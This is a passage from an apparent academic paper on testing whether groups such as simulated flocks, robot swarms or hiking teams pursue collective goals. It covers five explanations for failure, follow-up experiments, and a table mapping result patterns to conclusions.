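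They then made a predator appear at steps 5 and 35 of a 60-step run. Birds that sensed it turned at random, and their stress spread to their neighbours. Over about 500 runs, alignment started to fall sooner after the second appearance, when a large flock had formed, than after the first. In a further analysis of 1,000 runs, single birds carried no detectable information about which quarter of the grid the predator had appeared in, but pairs of birds taken together did for the second predator. Maisto and colleagues interpret this as collective knowledge, which might help explain the faster response.

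The birds' own rules suggest simpler explanations. At step 5 the birds were still lining up and had little alignment to lose, so we would expect alignment to fall later even though stress spread the same way both times. The information in pairs probably has a simple explanation too. A flock can head in any of four directions, so one bird's heading gives no information about a predator. But when neighbours in a well-aligned flock face different ways, something has probably disturbed them. An observer who compares the birds can use this information, but the simulation does not show that the flock uses it.

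The predator perturbs the flock, but the researchers did not name a goal for the flock and test whether the flock still reached it. The flock fell into disorder. An agent-level model might have predicted that the birds would re-form within a certain number of steps, and one could score that prediction against the birds' rules. The method may be most useful in perturbation tests for finding a group's boundary from data. Stapleton and Froese would still ask whether the flock does anything to maintain that boundary.

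### Five reasons why a group might fail

A failed test can't prove that a group had no goal. Scheffler pointed out that a creature can pursue a real goal and never reach it. His example of an alchemist who seeks a stone that does not exist shows that reaching the goal can be the wrong thing to score. Barandiaran and Rama describe a migrating bird that still flies towards a breeding ground that climate change has ruined. The bird's goal predicts its direction of flight even though it can't breed successfully there.

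If an experimenter removes the lamp from the robots' hall, a goal model can still predict where the robots will search and that they will approach the lamp if it returns. A simple rule might predict the same search, so the experimenter should also let the group discover that the lamp is missing. A group pursuing the goal should then give up or look elsewhere, while a group following a rule will continue for as long as the trigger is present, as the ants did around the tuna oil.

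When the object does exist and another route is open, a failure can have several causes. Suppose eight hikers regularly carry a crate of supplies up a valley path to a mountain hut. A landslip blocks the path, and the crate does not arrive, even though a longer path over a ridge is still open.

The hikers may have no collective goal. Perhaps each wants only to reach the hut in time for dinner and helps with the crate because it is going the same way. In Butterfill and Sinigaglia's terms, "reach the hut" is then a goal of each hiker's actions separately. The experimenter can test this by opening a footpath past the landslip that is wide enough for a person but too narrow for the crate. If the hikers have only private aims, they will take the footpath and leave the crate behind. If getting the crate to the hut is their collective goal, enough of them will stay to carry it over the ridge.

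The modeller may have named the wrong goal. For example, the hikers may want to feed the hut's guests, who have moved to a camp in the valley. To find out, the experimenter lists both goals, moves the guests in some new trials but not in others, and records where the crate goes. In a biological example from Bourrat and Barron, people once believed that a worker bee's role was to serve the queen, which hid how workers collectively control her. Bourrat and Barron also note that a goal depends on the time span considered. A cheetah can be said to aim at catching its prey over a short span and at producing offspring over a longer one. The modeller should therefore specify the time span along with the goal.

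The hikers may fail because they lack ability or information. The crate may be too heavy to carry over the ridge, or they may not know about the second path. The experimenter can keep the goal the same and supply one missing thing at a time, first a lighter crate and then a map. If the hikers succeed once they have the map, they lacked information. Having a guide lead them over the ridge would be a worse test, because the guide would also take over the planning. Misleading information can cause failure too. DiFrisco and Gawne mention insects that lay their eggs on car bonnets and panes of glass, apparently mistaking them for water. In such cases, the experimenter can remove the misleading cue.

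The hikers may have failed because the modeller drew the group's boundary in the wrong place. Suppose a warden at the hut had been directing them by radio, and the landslip brought down the radio mast. The eight hikers were then only part of the system that used to deliver the crate. Reconnecting the radio would restore success, but it wouldn't show whether the hikers had needed the warden's decisions or only the warden's information, because it would restore both. To separate the two explanations, the experimenter can give the hikers the warden's map and leave the radio off. If they now deliver the crate, they lacked only information. If they succeed only when the warden makes the decisions, the modeller should include the warden in the group and repeat the test. Bourrat and Barron warn against the mistake of attributing to a part a goal that belongs only to a larger whole.

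A group that pursues its goal competently in ordinary conditions may still fail when a change is beyond its normal range, such as a blizzard for hikers. If the change is a detour, the experimenter can shorten it in steps, for example from a day to an hour to ten minutes. Hikers who pursue the goal should manage short detours and fail more often as the detours get longer, while hikers who merely follow the usual path will fail at even the shortest one. Hikers may also fail a long detour because they get tired, which is a lack of ability. Adding hikers while keeping the detour the same length would show whether strength was the limit.

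Each follow-up test needs its own forecast, because otherwise a defender of the goal model could explain away any failure. Suppose the hikers have a 0.8 probability of success with a map if they lacked only information, and a 0.1 probability if they have no collective goal. One success then favours the missing-information explanation by 8 to 1, and one failure favours the absence of a goal by 4.5 to 1. Trying several repairs makes a misleading success more likely. If each of five useless repairs has a 10 per cent chance of appearing to work by luck, the chance that at least one will is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41 per cent.

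### From results to conclusions

The conclusions below assume that the modellers fixed the goal, the group's abilities and the range of changes in advance and repeated the trials.

| Pattern of results | Conclusion it allows | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| The group succeeds, and both models predicted success | The goal fits, but the test does not favour either model | Whether the group would succeed if its usual rules led elsewhere |
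| The goal model beats the members' old rules but ties with a model in which they readapt | The goal is a good summary of what the members' learning produces | Whether the two models differ under other changes |
| The goal model beats the strongest available component-level model under several kinds of change | The group is a collective agent in the behavioural sense, within that range | Whether a better model of the members would catch up |
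| The group also keeps its joint judgements consistent and changes plan when it receives new information | The group probably meets List and Pettit's conditions | Whether it has needs of its own |
| The group also maintains its own boundary and acts to preserve itself | The group is a good candidate for agency in the enactive sense | Whether it has any experience or point of view |
| The group succeeds, but follows a leader's false beliefs | The goal model mainly describes the leader | Whether the group would manage with another leader |
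| The group fails, and its members pursue private aims when these conflict with the joint outcome | The group lacks the proposed collective goal in those conditions | Whether it has a different collective goal |
| The group fails, but another goal listed in advance predicts new trials | The modeller named the wrong goal | Whether a narrower or broader goal fits equally well |
| The group fails, but succeeds with a map or a lighter load | The goal may be right, and the list of abilities was wrong | Whether a model of the members predicts the same recovery |
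| The group fails until an outsider resumes making decisions | The modeller drew the boundary too narrowly | Whether the outsider alone is the agent |
| The group succeeds after small changes and fails after large ones | The goal model works within a limited range | Whether ability, information or something else sets the limit |
| The group fails even after small changes, and no follow-up restores success | The proposed goal does not describe the group | Whether an untested goal does |
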